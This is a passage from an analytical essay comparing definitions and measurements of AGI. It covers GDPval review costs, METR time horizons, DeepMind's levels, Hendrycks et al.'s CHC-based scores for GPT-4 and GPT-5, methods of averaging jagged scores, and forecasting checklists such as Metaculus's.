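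A more serious limitation is that the tasks exclude physical work and anything that requires proprietary software, a lot of tacit knowledge or communication with other people. Each request also contains all the context the model needs, whereas an office worker often has to find out what the boss wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. In the first round, models did best on tasks that take an expert less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer.

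### What checking costs

GDPval also shows how much depends on the word "autonomous". GPT-5 finished the tasks about 90 times faster than the experts. But suppose an expert has to review each piece of work and redo it if it isn't good enough. With *M* for the model's time, *R* for review time, *H* for the time the expert needs to do the task alone and *w* for the model's win rate, the expected time is

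*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

The experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took four or five minutes per task and had a win rate of 39%. If an expert reviews GPT-5's attempt and redoes the task the other 61% of the time, the average task takes 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert works only 1.12 times faster than without the model. With the older GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the expert would have been slower than working alone. A model starts to save time at a win rate of about 28%.

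Checking limits how much time a better model can save. If the win rate were 100% and nothing else changed, the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each piece, and the work would go about 3.6 times faster. It would go 90 times faster only if nobody needed to check. Patwardhan and colleagues note that reviewers get quicker with practice, and they don't count the time someone would spend reviewing a human colleague's work, so the formula slightly understates the time a model saves.

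Whether anyone can safely skip the check depends on how bad the failures are. Other experts reviewed a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost and most often judged its work acceptable but not as good as the human's. They called about 3% of the losses catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. If GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, that is roughly one catastrophic failure in every 55 tasks. An employee with that record who did one seven-hour task a day would fail catastrophically about every eleven weeks. Later models may well be safer than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, but win rates alone can't show that.

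### Whole projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects because clients usually want a complete project whose parts fit together. A high score on separate pieces of work doesn't guarantee a high score on whole projects, because a system that gets 99% of steps right can still fail most 100-step jobs.

Scores from September 2026 suggest that single tasks and long projects measure different things. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, tested OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the company's own version of GDPval, Astra scored about 45 points lower than Sol on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess. On the usual form of that scale, Sol would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Astra took only 24 turns per task to Sol's 45, so it may have put less work into each one. On AA-Briefcase,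 which consists of multi-week projects with many linked tasks and thousands of source files, Astra scored about 90 points higher, enough to win about 63% of comparisons. These gaps don't show whether either model would beat a human team.

Astra looks less capable on tests with a fixed standard. Artificial Analysis found that it met every criterion on 31% of attempts on GDP.pdf, which requires reasoning over professional documents. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* have no GDPval score, but they list 41.4% for Astra on AutomationBench, a test of professional work, compared with 18.1% for Sol. Astra scores 69% on Artificial Analysis's own implementation of a business workflow test with almost the same name, so the setup of such a benchmark may affect the score as much as the model does.

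### Time horizons and reliability

METR measures how long a task an AI system can handle, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. The tasks are largely in software. METR fits a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and the system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve reaches 50%. A system with a ten-hour horizon succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person ten hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

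The 80% horizon is much shorter, because success falls off gradually. A system fails at some short tasks and succeeds at some long ones. A simple version of the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success at a task of length *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* measures how steeply success falls. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1 instead of 1 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *h* divided by 4^(1/*k*). Suppose *h* is ten hours. If *k* is 1, halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success, and the 80% horizon is two and a half hours. If *k* is 0.5, it is only about 37 minutes. Many jobs need better than 80%. With *k* at 1, a system with a ten-hour horizon would reach 99% only on tasks of about six minutes.

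The same system can therefore look ready for a full day's work or only a short task, depending on the reliability required. A 50% success rate is fine when a person can quickly check the result, such as by running a program's tests. Three independent attempts would then produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But that success rate is too low for filing tax returns, where checking the result may take nearly as long as producing it.

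METR warns that its longest measurements are unreliable with its current set of tasks. If a system succeeds at nearly all the tasks, including the longest, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. Small changes in the tasks or the fitting method can then change the estimate a lot. A very long horizon is better evidence that the tasks are too easy for the system than that it can do a specific number of hours of work.

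The systems of late 2026 therefore don't meet the charter's definition if it includes physical work and measures work by hours, because they can't do most manual jobs. If it covers only desk work, they arguably outperform professionals at most self-contained tasks, but nobody has shown that they can do most desk jobs without supervision, and "highly autonomous" is the part of the definition they are furthest from meeting.

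### Is paid work a good measure of intelligence?

Paid work is an odd measure of intelligence, because wages depend on scarcity, bargaining power and law as well as on how hard the work is. A nanny is paid for work that a parent does at home for nothing, though it takes the same intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made the related complaint that the charter treats unpaid work as less important. Machines have also taken over much paid work without being intelligent. People were once employed as "computers" to do arithmetic, which a pocket calculator does better. The charter's definition also doesn't require a system to be able to learn something new, which Chollet considers the essence of intelligence.

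The best reply is that the charter's definition doesn't have to measure intelligence. People pay for work because they want it done, so a system that can do most of it matters whether or not it is intelligent in some deeper sense. Paid work also leaves a record of job descriptions, wages and finished products, and experienced people can judge whether those products are good. Patwardhan told Axios that GDPval finally let OpenAI measure its models "in the real world — not just on academic tests", and called this a key way to track progress towards AGI (*Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work*, 2025).

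The reply works better for employment than for GDPval, because nobody bought the 220 pieces of work that the experts graded, and a grader who prefers one slide deck to another isn't risking any money on it. A stricter check would be whether employers who could hire either a person or an AI system chose the system, kept it on and stopped reviewing its work. The result would take years and depend partly on regulation and habit, but it would directly test whether a system meets the charter's definition, including the autonomy that GDPval leaves out.

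## Percentiles of human skill: Google DeepMind's levels and "minimal AGI"

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines AGI by what a system can do, whether or not anyone has put it to work. This is quicker than waiting for employers to decide whether to use it. The paper also replaces the single threshold with a series of levels, like those engineers use for self-driving cars. Most of the levels compare the system with a percentile of skilled people.

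### From an unskilled person to everyone

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade a system's performance and separately classify it as narrow or general. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one does "a wide range of non-physical tasks", including learning new skills.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Paying people online to do small tasks |
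| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso, later renamed Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
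| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated that year's chatbots Emerging AGI overall, because they judged them competent at short essays and simple coding but only emerging at most tasks, such as mathematics and getting facts right. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the systems of around 2024 were still at that level on this scheme.

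"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so the scheme compares a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes Competent much stricter than it sounds. If one adult in 100 can program, a system as good as the median programmer programs better than 99.5% of adults. A Competent AGI would need to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, and if many of those tasks are specialised, no human would qualify. Morris and colleagues don't always keep to this comparison. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, although their table requires the 90th percentile of people who can draw.

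For a fixed set of tasks, each level is strictly harder to reach than the one below it. The levels cover most of the range of AGI definitions, from those that compare a machine with an unskilled person to those that compare it with everyone. Morris and colleagues assign the Emerging level to the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. They put Legg's early definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, at Competent, and OpenAI's charter at Virtuoso. They don't explain why the charter belongs so high, even though a system could outperform the typical worker at most paid work well before it reached the 99th percentile.

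A general system at level 5 is called "Artificial Superintelligence". It has to beat the best person at most tasks, but it can do so by any margin, so it might not meet Bostrom's definition, which requires it to be much smarter. It is closer to what Hassabis, who runs the company, calls AGI. So people at Google DeepMind use both "AGI" and "superintelligence" for similar machines.

### How many tasks are "most"?

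A system's level depends on how well it does on most tasks, but Morris and colleagues don't specify what share counts as most. To make the rule exact, let *m* be that share, and let *B*(*p*) be the share of tasks on which a system reaches percentile *p* of skilled adults. The system reaches the level whose threshold is percentile *p* if *B*(*p*) ≥ *m*.

Suppose a system reaches the 99th percentile on 60% of tasks and the 60th percentile on another 30%, but does worse than an unskilled person on the last 10%. Its level depends entirely on *m*:

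| Share of tasks required | Level of the system |
|---|---|
| 50% | Exceptional |
| 90% | Competent |
| 95% | Not even Emerging |

Morris and colleagues expect the right share to be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and people still count as generally intelligent. That would rule out the first row, but the verdicts in the other two rows still differ greatly.

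*Levels of AGI* doesn't list the tasks to be tested. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, complained in *AGI Defined* about the missing list and the lack of a method for choosing one. The paper does name some kinds of ability, including linguistic, mathematical, spatial, social and creative ones, and it calls for a "living benchmark" to which testers could keep adding tasks. DeepLearning.AI also thought that the levels would make it harder for OpenAI or Microsoft to change what counted as AGI under their contract. But without an agreed list, either company could have done so by choosing different tasks.

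It makes sense not to fix the list of tasks, because nobody can write down everything a general intelligence could do. Morris and colleagues think it is easier to show that a system hasn't reached a given level of AGI than to show that it has, because testers only have to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Read literally, this is an every-task rule, because testers could still find failures in a system that did 99% of tasks. Elsewhere they allow some failures, as long as these are too specialised or unusual to matter in practice.

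### Grades of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, the second of whom also works at Google DeepMind, want more than two categories of generality because regulators need to know how many parts of society an AI agent could affect. Below is their scale, without a zero grade for systems that can't do anything:

| Grade | What the agent can do | Their examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One task, with no transfer even to closely related ones | AlphaGo |
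| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in the majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

The scale separates AlphaGo from a self-driving car, while the DeepMind scheme would put both in the same column. The scale's top two grades also distinguish competence in most domains from competence at every task, and that difference often determines whether a system meets a definition of AGI.

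But these grades reveal little about skill. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both get G.3, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit Claude with stronger reasoning and the ability to pursue more complex goals. The grades also require an agent to operate "successfully" without specifying how good its work must be. If poor work counted, ChatGPT-3.5 arguably deserved G.4, since it could produce something on almost any subject. Reporting *B*(*p*) for several percentiles would be more informative, such as the share of tasks on which a system beats the median skilled adult and the share on which it beats 99% of skilled adults. This would require the missing list of tasks.

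### Autonomy as a separate scale

OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of the definition of AGI. Morris and colleagues instead give it its own scale, which describes how people use a system:

| Level | Role of the AI | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | People do everything |
| 1 | Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts of it |
| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when someone asks |
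| 3 | Collaborator | A person and the AI work as equals |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads, and a person guides it or does parts of the task |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous |

Someone could use a superintelligence only as a tool without changing its level of AGI. It is sensible to separate level from autonomy, because a system's owner decides how much freedom to give it and might reasonably restrict a very capable one. The drawback is that a high level of AGI doesn't guarantee that people can leave the system to do a job unsupervised.

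Morris and colleagues also estimated how capable a system must be for each kind of use to succeed, and described risks for both scales. They thought full autonomy would probably require Virtuoso AGI or superintelligence. Companies have since deployed agents whose level of AGI no one has measured, so it is hard to tell whether this estimate was right.

### Above the median at everything

A machine at the 50th percentile of every skill would have a more even set of skills than most people. The earlier figure of one person in 1,024 being above the median on all ten skills rests on the assumption that the skills are unrelated.

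That share can be much higher if skills are correlated. In a simple model, a person's score on skill *i* is *G* + *E*ᵢ, where *G* is a general ability that affects every score and *E*ᵢ affects only that skill. If *G* and all the *E*ᵢ are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero, the correlation between any two scores is 0.5.

A person is above the median on all ten skills if *G* is larger than each of −*E*₁, −*E*₂ and so on up to −*E*₁₀. Together with *G*, these are eleven independent draws from the same distribution, so *G* is the largest one time in eleven. About 9% of people would therefore be above the median on every skill, instead of 0.1%. Giving *G* more or less weight changes the correlation:

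| Correlation between any two skills | Share above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 0.3 | About 1 in 27 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.8 | About 1 in 4 |
| 1 | 1 in 2 |

With 100 skills and a correlation of 0.5, the share falls to one in 101. Requiring most skills instead of all of them raises the share a lot. In the same model with ten skills, *G* is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven draws, so a person is equally likely to be above the median on any number of skills from zero to ten. Five people in eleven would be above the median on at least six.

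A machine that was "typical at everything" wouldn't have to be brilliant, even though typical people fall short of that standard. If it were exactly at the median on all ten skills, its average would be ordinary, and it would be unusual only in having no weaknesses.

### Ten faculties

DeepMind researchers, including Morris and Legg, have since proposed a test of this kind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give AI systems and a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions, with the same tools. They would then work out what percentage of the people each system outperforms in each faculty.

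Unlike the earlier levels, this approach would use the same comparison group for every task, a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Because the group would include people with no special skill in the task, the 50th percentile on specialised tasks would be much easier to reach than it would be among skilled adults.

Burnell and colleagues describe three profiles of AI systems. The first is below the human median in at least one of ten faculties and probably struggles with some real-world work. The second is above the median in all ten, and they say it matches the abilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". The third reaches the 99th percentile in all ten and can match "almost anyone".

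The claim about the median is true of each faculty separately, but not of the whole profile. A system just above the median in every faculty beats half of people in each, but which half varies between faculties. If the faculties had a correlation of 0.5, only about one person in 11 would be worse than the system at all ten, so most people would beat it at something. At the 99th percentile, a different 1% of people could be ahead in each faculty, so up to 10% could still beat the system in at least one. With the same correlation of 0.5, roughly one person in 100,000 would be in the top 1% for all ten faculties.

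Combining many abilities into one faculty can also hide weaknesses. Memory, for instance, covers knowing facts, recalling particular events and remembering to do something later. If testers averaged the scores for these, a system that knew an enormous number of facts but forgot every conversation might still be above the human median. Burnell and colleagues don't specify how to combine scores, but they suggest that more sophisticated statistics might work better than adding them.

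They have not scored any real system, and the three profiles they plot are hypothetical. Many of the tests don't exist yet, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests that do exist are public, so developers' training data may contain the answers. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition on Kaggle, a data-science site, to build new tests that fill the gaps.

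### Minimal, full and Exceptional AGI

Legg described a simpler scale to the mathematician Hannah Fry on Google DeepMind's podcast, in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (December 2025). According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, an AI agent is a minimal AGI if it can do the kinds of thinking that most people ordinarily do. A full AGI could do everything human minds can, up to feats such as devising a new scientific theory or writing a symphony. Artificial superintelligence comes after that.

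Full AGI is close to Hassabis's definition. Minimal AGI is much easier to reach, and probably easier than Competent AGI, because most people don't typically draft contracts or write software. It is also a fairer human standard than being above the median at everything. Suppose the test has ten tasks, each of which 90% of adults can do. If the tasks were unrelated, 35% of people could do all ten (0.9^10). With the correlation of 0.5 used earlier, about 60% could.

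DeepMind uses a higher standard when it plans for danger. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) focuses on Exceptional AGI, the renamed level 4. It defines this as a system that matches or exceeds the "99th percentile of skilled adults" across "a wide range of non-physical tasks". Morris and colleagues use the same phrase about tasks to describe a general system, but their rule requires most tasks, which a wide range may not include. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that developers will build powerful AI systems by 2030. They leave new risks from superintelligence to later work.

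Whether the systems of late 2026 qualify depends on which of these standards is used. Part of the 2023 assessment is out of date, since mathematics is no longer an obvious weakness and the best models win or tie most comparisons with experienced professionals on self-contained desk tasks. They may well be Competent at most such tasks. But Morris and colleagues also require a general system to learn new skills and know when to ask for help, and in April Hassabis still listed continual learning among the missing abilities. Minimal AGI is also doubtful, as Legg gave it only a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. There is no good evidence that any system has reached Exceptional AGI, let alone full AGI.

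## A well-educated adult, measured with tests of human intelligence

DeepMind's test of ten faculties has no scores yet, but an earlier test of similar faculties does. *A Definition of AGI*, published in October 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, defines AGI as an AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. The co-authors include the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the longtime critic of language models Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the paper's test.

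The machine has to match one adult, not the combined knowledge of all educated people, and it doesn't need the specialised skills of any profession. This makes the definition much easier to meet than Hassabis's. But "well-educated" is misleading, because a college degree isn't enough. Only a system that scores 100% is AGI, and that score represents someone who has mastered everything on the test. The test covers calculus, art history and keeping a musical beat, so few people would get full marks. Read literally, the definition excludes a system that could do most office jobs but couldn't keep a beat.

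### A map of human abilities

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Later researchers found that some scores correlate more closely than others. They used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests by how closely their scores rise and fall together.

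Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory combines the results of many such studies. It has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major intelligence tests that psychologists give in person have followed it, at least implicitly, since around 2000. The theory has critics, and *g* has more. Some of them think *g* only summarises test scores and doesn't cause them.

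Hendrycks and colleagues adapted CHC theory into ten domains worth 10 points each, and divided each domain into narrower abilities. They specify tasks, with examples, instead of a fixed set of questions. They test adaptation, for instance, with a card-sorting game in which the player has to work out a hidden rule from feedback on whether each move was right. To test long-term memory, someone might ask the system for the name of a person it met yesterday.

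Some of the scoring is generous. A model gets 1 point for science if it is proficient in physics, chemistry or biology, and the full 2 points if it is proficient in any two, so it could get full marks without knowing any biology. Specifying tasks lets testers use the best questions available and rephrase them to catch a model that has memorised the answers. But it also requires testers to use their judgment, so two of them might give the same model different scores.

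### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | Nowhere |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | Nowhere |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Finding the rule behind a pattern, adapting to feedback |
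| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Holding sounds, images and video in mind |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Mainly making up facts |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Mainly perception and visual reasoning |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Mainly speech sounds, rhythm and music |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

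A model gets no extra credit for being better than a person. GPT-5 reads, writes and calculates much faster than people, but its speed at each is worth only 1 point. It got nothing for the other seven kinds of speed, such as reacting to a picture or moving a mouse pointer.

### Jaggedness

Researchers call such an uneven set of scores jagged. Both models do best in areas like general knowledge and writing, where they can draw on huge amounts of training text. They do worst at things most people hardly notice they can do. GPT-5, for example, can solve calculus problems and write well, but it can't remember what happened the day before.

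The models of 2026 are also uneven, even compared with each other. On *AGC-Bench* (2026), a test of creativity, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 led overall, but no model led in every domain.

Jaggedness is easy to miss because developers find ways around a model's weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they make a system look more general than it is. For example, a model that makes up facts can search the web, and a model with no long-term memory can use its large working memory to reread a whole project each time someone asks about it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that rereading everything takes a lot of computation and stops working when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

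Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that people also rely on writing, libraries and other tools, so testing a model without its tools is like testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write. He is right that nobody should lose points for using a notebook. But a notebook is much less useful to someone with amnesia, who has to reread all of it every morning and may not know which page matters. A fair test would allow the tools and use a task that lasts several weeks.

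### What would close the gaps

In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Adam Khoja, one of the co-authors, and the writer Laura Hiscott go through the missing points and conclude that ordinary engineering can probably fix everything except long-term memory storage. Several weaknesses that look separate may come from poor vision. On Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test made of visual patterns, leading models did worse than most people when given the pictures, but scored 15 to 40 points higher, above most people, when given the same problems in words. Vision was also improving quickly. On part of a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in 2025, while people average 88.9%.

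They think memory needs a breakthrough, but perhaps one no bigger than the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028. *Continual Learning*, a blog post responding to the definition, argues that AGI's arrival is impossible to predict because models can't yet keep learning. That seems too strong, since people can put probabilities on breakthroughs, but the need for one is a good reason to give a wide range of dates.

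There don't seem to be any published scores for 2026 models. In August 2026, the definition's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Khoja later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in his forecast, but gave no score. Today's best models would probably beat 57%, since they have improved at so much else. But if they still got zero for memory storage, they couldn't score more than 90%.

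### What an average hides

A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in the tenth has an ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of 90%. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. He uses a family of averages,

*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*₁₀^*p*) / 10)^(1/*p*)

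where the *s* values are the domain scores and *p* controls how much a strength can make up for a weakness. When *p* is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is stricter still. His measure is the average of *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Fourati's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in all ten domains | 90% | 90% | 90% |
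| 100% in nine, 1% in the tenth | 90% | 63% | About 56% |
| 100% in nine, 0% in the tenth | 90% | 0% | About 36% |
| GPT-4, as Fourati calculates it | 27% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5, as Fourati calculates it | 58% | 16% | 24% |

Fourati's arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the current official score. GPT-5's true geometric mean would be zero. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks to keep the formulas working, and the result depends heavily on that replacement value. With a value a thousand times smaller, GPT-5 would have scored about 8%. His combined measure is much less sensitive and would still be about 22% with a true zero.

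The second and third rows of the table show the flaw in the geometric mean. An increase from 0% to 1% in one domain raises the geometric mean by 63 points, although a memory that works 1% of the time is nearly as useless as none. The arithmetic mean has the opposite flaw, because it gives a tenth point in mathematics the same weight as a first point in memory.

Fourati supports his measure by comparing it with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%, which is closer to his 24% than to the arithmetic mean of 58%. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark score depends on how hard its designers made the questions, and an easier set of puzzles would have favoured the arithmetic mean. He also thinks that even 24% is too high, since the domain scores are themselves averages. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% with a geometric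 mean within that domain.

A simpler option is to set a minimum for each ability. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) does this for a few abilities, including memory, so that a system can't make up for falling short in one of them by doing very well at something else.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They themselves give the example of a system that scores 90% overall with no long-term memory, and they recommend publishing all ten scores instead of just the total. They also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which fits a strict average better than the one they chose. The choice of average doesn't affect which systems count as AGI, because every average gives the same answer at 100%. It does affect claims such as "halfway to AGI" and forecasts like Khoja's that use a lower threshold, since a system could score 95%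 with only half marks for memory.

### Do human tests work on machines?

Before psychologists rely on a test, they try it on a representative sample of people. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) explains that they check whether the results are consistent and whether the test measures what it is supposed to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that a test that works on people may not work on anything else. To compare people and machines, researchers would need evidence of measurement invariance, which means that the same score reflects the same amount of the underlying ability in both.

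A person who can hold a list of nonsense words in mind and put them in alphabetical order can probably remember a few sounds too, because the two abilities tend to go together in people. GPT-5, however, got full marks for working memory with text and none with sound, so a tester who had used only the text tasks would have concluded that its working memory was excellent.

Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by testing many narrow abilities separately and treating success on their examples as necessary but not sufficient. Their score works reasonably well as a checklist of what a system can do, since a machine that remembers faces has that ability regardless of how it does so. The problem is greater for the ten domains and their equal weights. CHC theory groups abilities by how they vary among people, and nobody has shown that the same groups make sense for machines. Hendrycks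 and colleagues concede that other weights could be reasonable.

The definition also doesn't settle whether an ability counts if the system shows it only when someone prompts it, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out. An employee who remembers a rule only when asked about it is much less useful than one who applies it unasked. Some of the memory tasks require the system to act unprompted, but the definition has no general rule about this.

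### The "rise and fall" of a general factor

Krakauer objects that the definition uses "general intelligence" in a different sense from psychologists, who use it to mean the correlation between abilities, not how many abilities someone has. He therefore looked for a general factor in AI by treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the test.

Krakauer collected the scores of 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks. Only 19 had scores on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among those 19, a single factor explained 90% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–60% in typical tests of people. Newer models are better at everything, which raises this figure. When he removed the effect of release date, it fell to 77%.

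He also compared models released around the same time. The factor explained 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from April to September 2024. He attributes the fall to companies building more specialised models, which may be right, but each figure comes from only seven models. Models were also approaching the maximum score on some benchmarks, and the small differences left between them could by themselves weaken the correlations. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, the figure fell to 64% for the newest group, but that group had only four models, too few to confirm a second factor.

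Krakauer's other evidence of specialisation is weaker than it looks. After he removes the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks are negative, which he interprets as trade-offs between skills. But removing the factor makes some negative correlations almost inevitable. If five benchmarks contribute equally to the factor, what remains of each model's five scores must add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one benchmark must be below it on others. If what remains also varies equally on each benchmark, the average correlation would be −0.25, close to Krakauer's −0.24.

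AI systems could be jagged even if there were a strong general factor. Suppose three models score 80, 90 and 100 on knowledge, and 10, 20 and 30 on memory. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, but all three models score much lower on memory. Krakauer's core benchmarks don't test long-term memory, vision or hearing, so his results provide little evidence about GPT-5's worst domains.

### A mind without a body

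According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory domains from McGrew's version of the CHC map when they made their AGI test. They explain that they want to measure the mind, not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also bases its test of generality on CHC theory, but it includes sensory and motor skill and concludes that a system without such skill lacks the full range of human cognitive abilities.

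Leaving out physical ability is defensible, since losing the use of one's limbs doesn't make anyone less intelligent. But the test doesn't leave it out consistently. It gives points for reaction time and for how quickly a system can draw circles with a mouse, which depend partly on the system's equipment. Deciding how to move through a crowded kitchen without spilling anything takes a good deal of thought, but the test covers this only indirectly, through questions about pictures and remembered places.

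## Test checklists and the dates forecasters attach to them

People can check a forecast of when AGI will arrive only if they agree on whether it has arrived. Hendrycks and colleagues' test is awkward for this purpose because it relies on testers' judgment. Forecasters have mostly used short checklists of tests instead.

The best known is Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. Anthony is Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who graded AGI from weak to full and who co-founded the site. The question originally asked about "artificial general intelligence", without the word "weakly", as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* shows. A single system has to meet four requirements:

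| Test | What the system must do |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former contest for chatbots |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on sentences with an ambiguous pronoun |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of students, using only images of the exam pages |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn this Atari game from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play |

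An example of a Winograd schema is "The van couldn't tow the trailer because it was too heavy". Here "it" means the trailer, but if the last word were "underpowered", it would mean the van. Grammar doesn't help, so the reader has to know something about towing.

The system must also be unified. For example, it must be able to explain its answer to an SAT problem or say what is on the screen while it plays the game. This requirement excludes a bundle of separate programs like MIRI's Kludge AI, but it allows a single chatbot that a developer has trained specially for the game.

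According to the question, a typical college-educated person could easily do all four tasks. This is exaggerated, since by definition only about a quarter of students reach the 75th percentile. But the standard is still far lower than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, whose test covers many more abilities.

### Three out of four?

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, argued that the game was the only test AI had left to pass. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with passing the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with passing the SAT.

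Those are three different models, and the question requires one system to do everything. This may not matter much, because newer models can usually do what older ones could. The claim about GPT-3 is doubtful, because OpenAI reported that it scored only about 78% on Winogrande, which the question gives as an example of a suitable set of schemas. Today's models are much better and would probably pass. The original wording of the SAT requirement also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which is hard to check for a model trained on much of the internet. Some later copies of the criteria omit this condition.

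The Turing test is the requirement people are most likely to argue about. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) calls it the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge can look for a machine's weak points and keep pressing on them, whereas an exam is the same for everyone who takes it. Metaculus's administrators have said they expect the judges to be reasonably well informed, so fooling people who know little about chatbots might not count.

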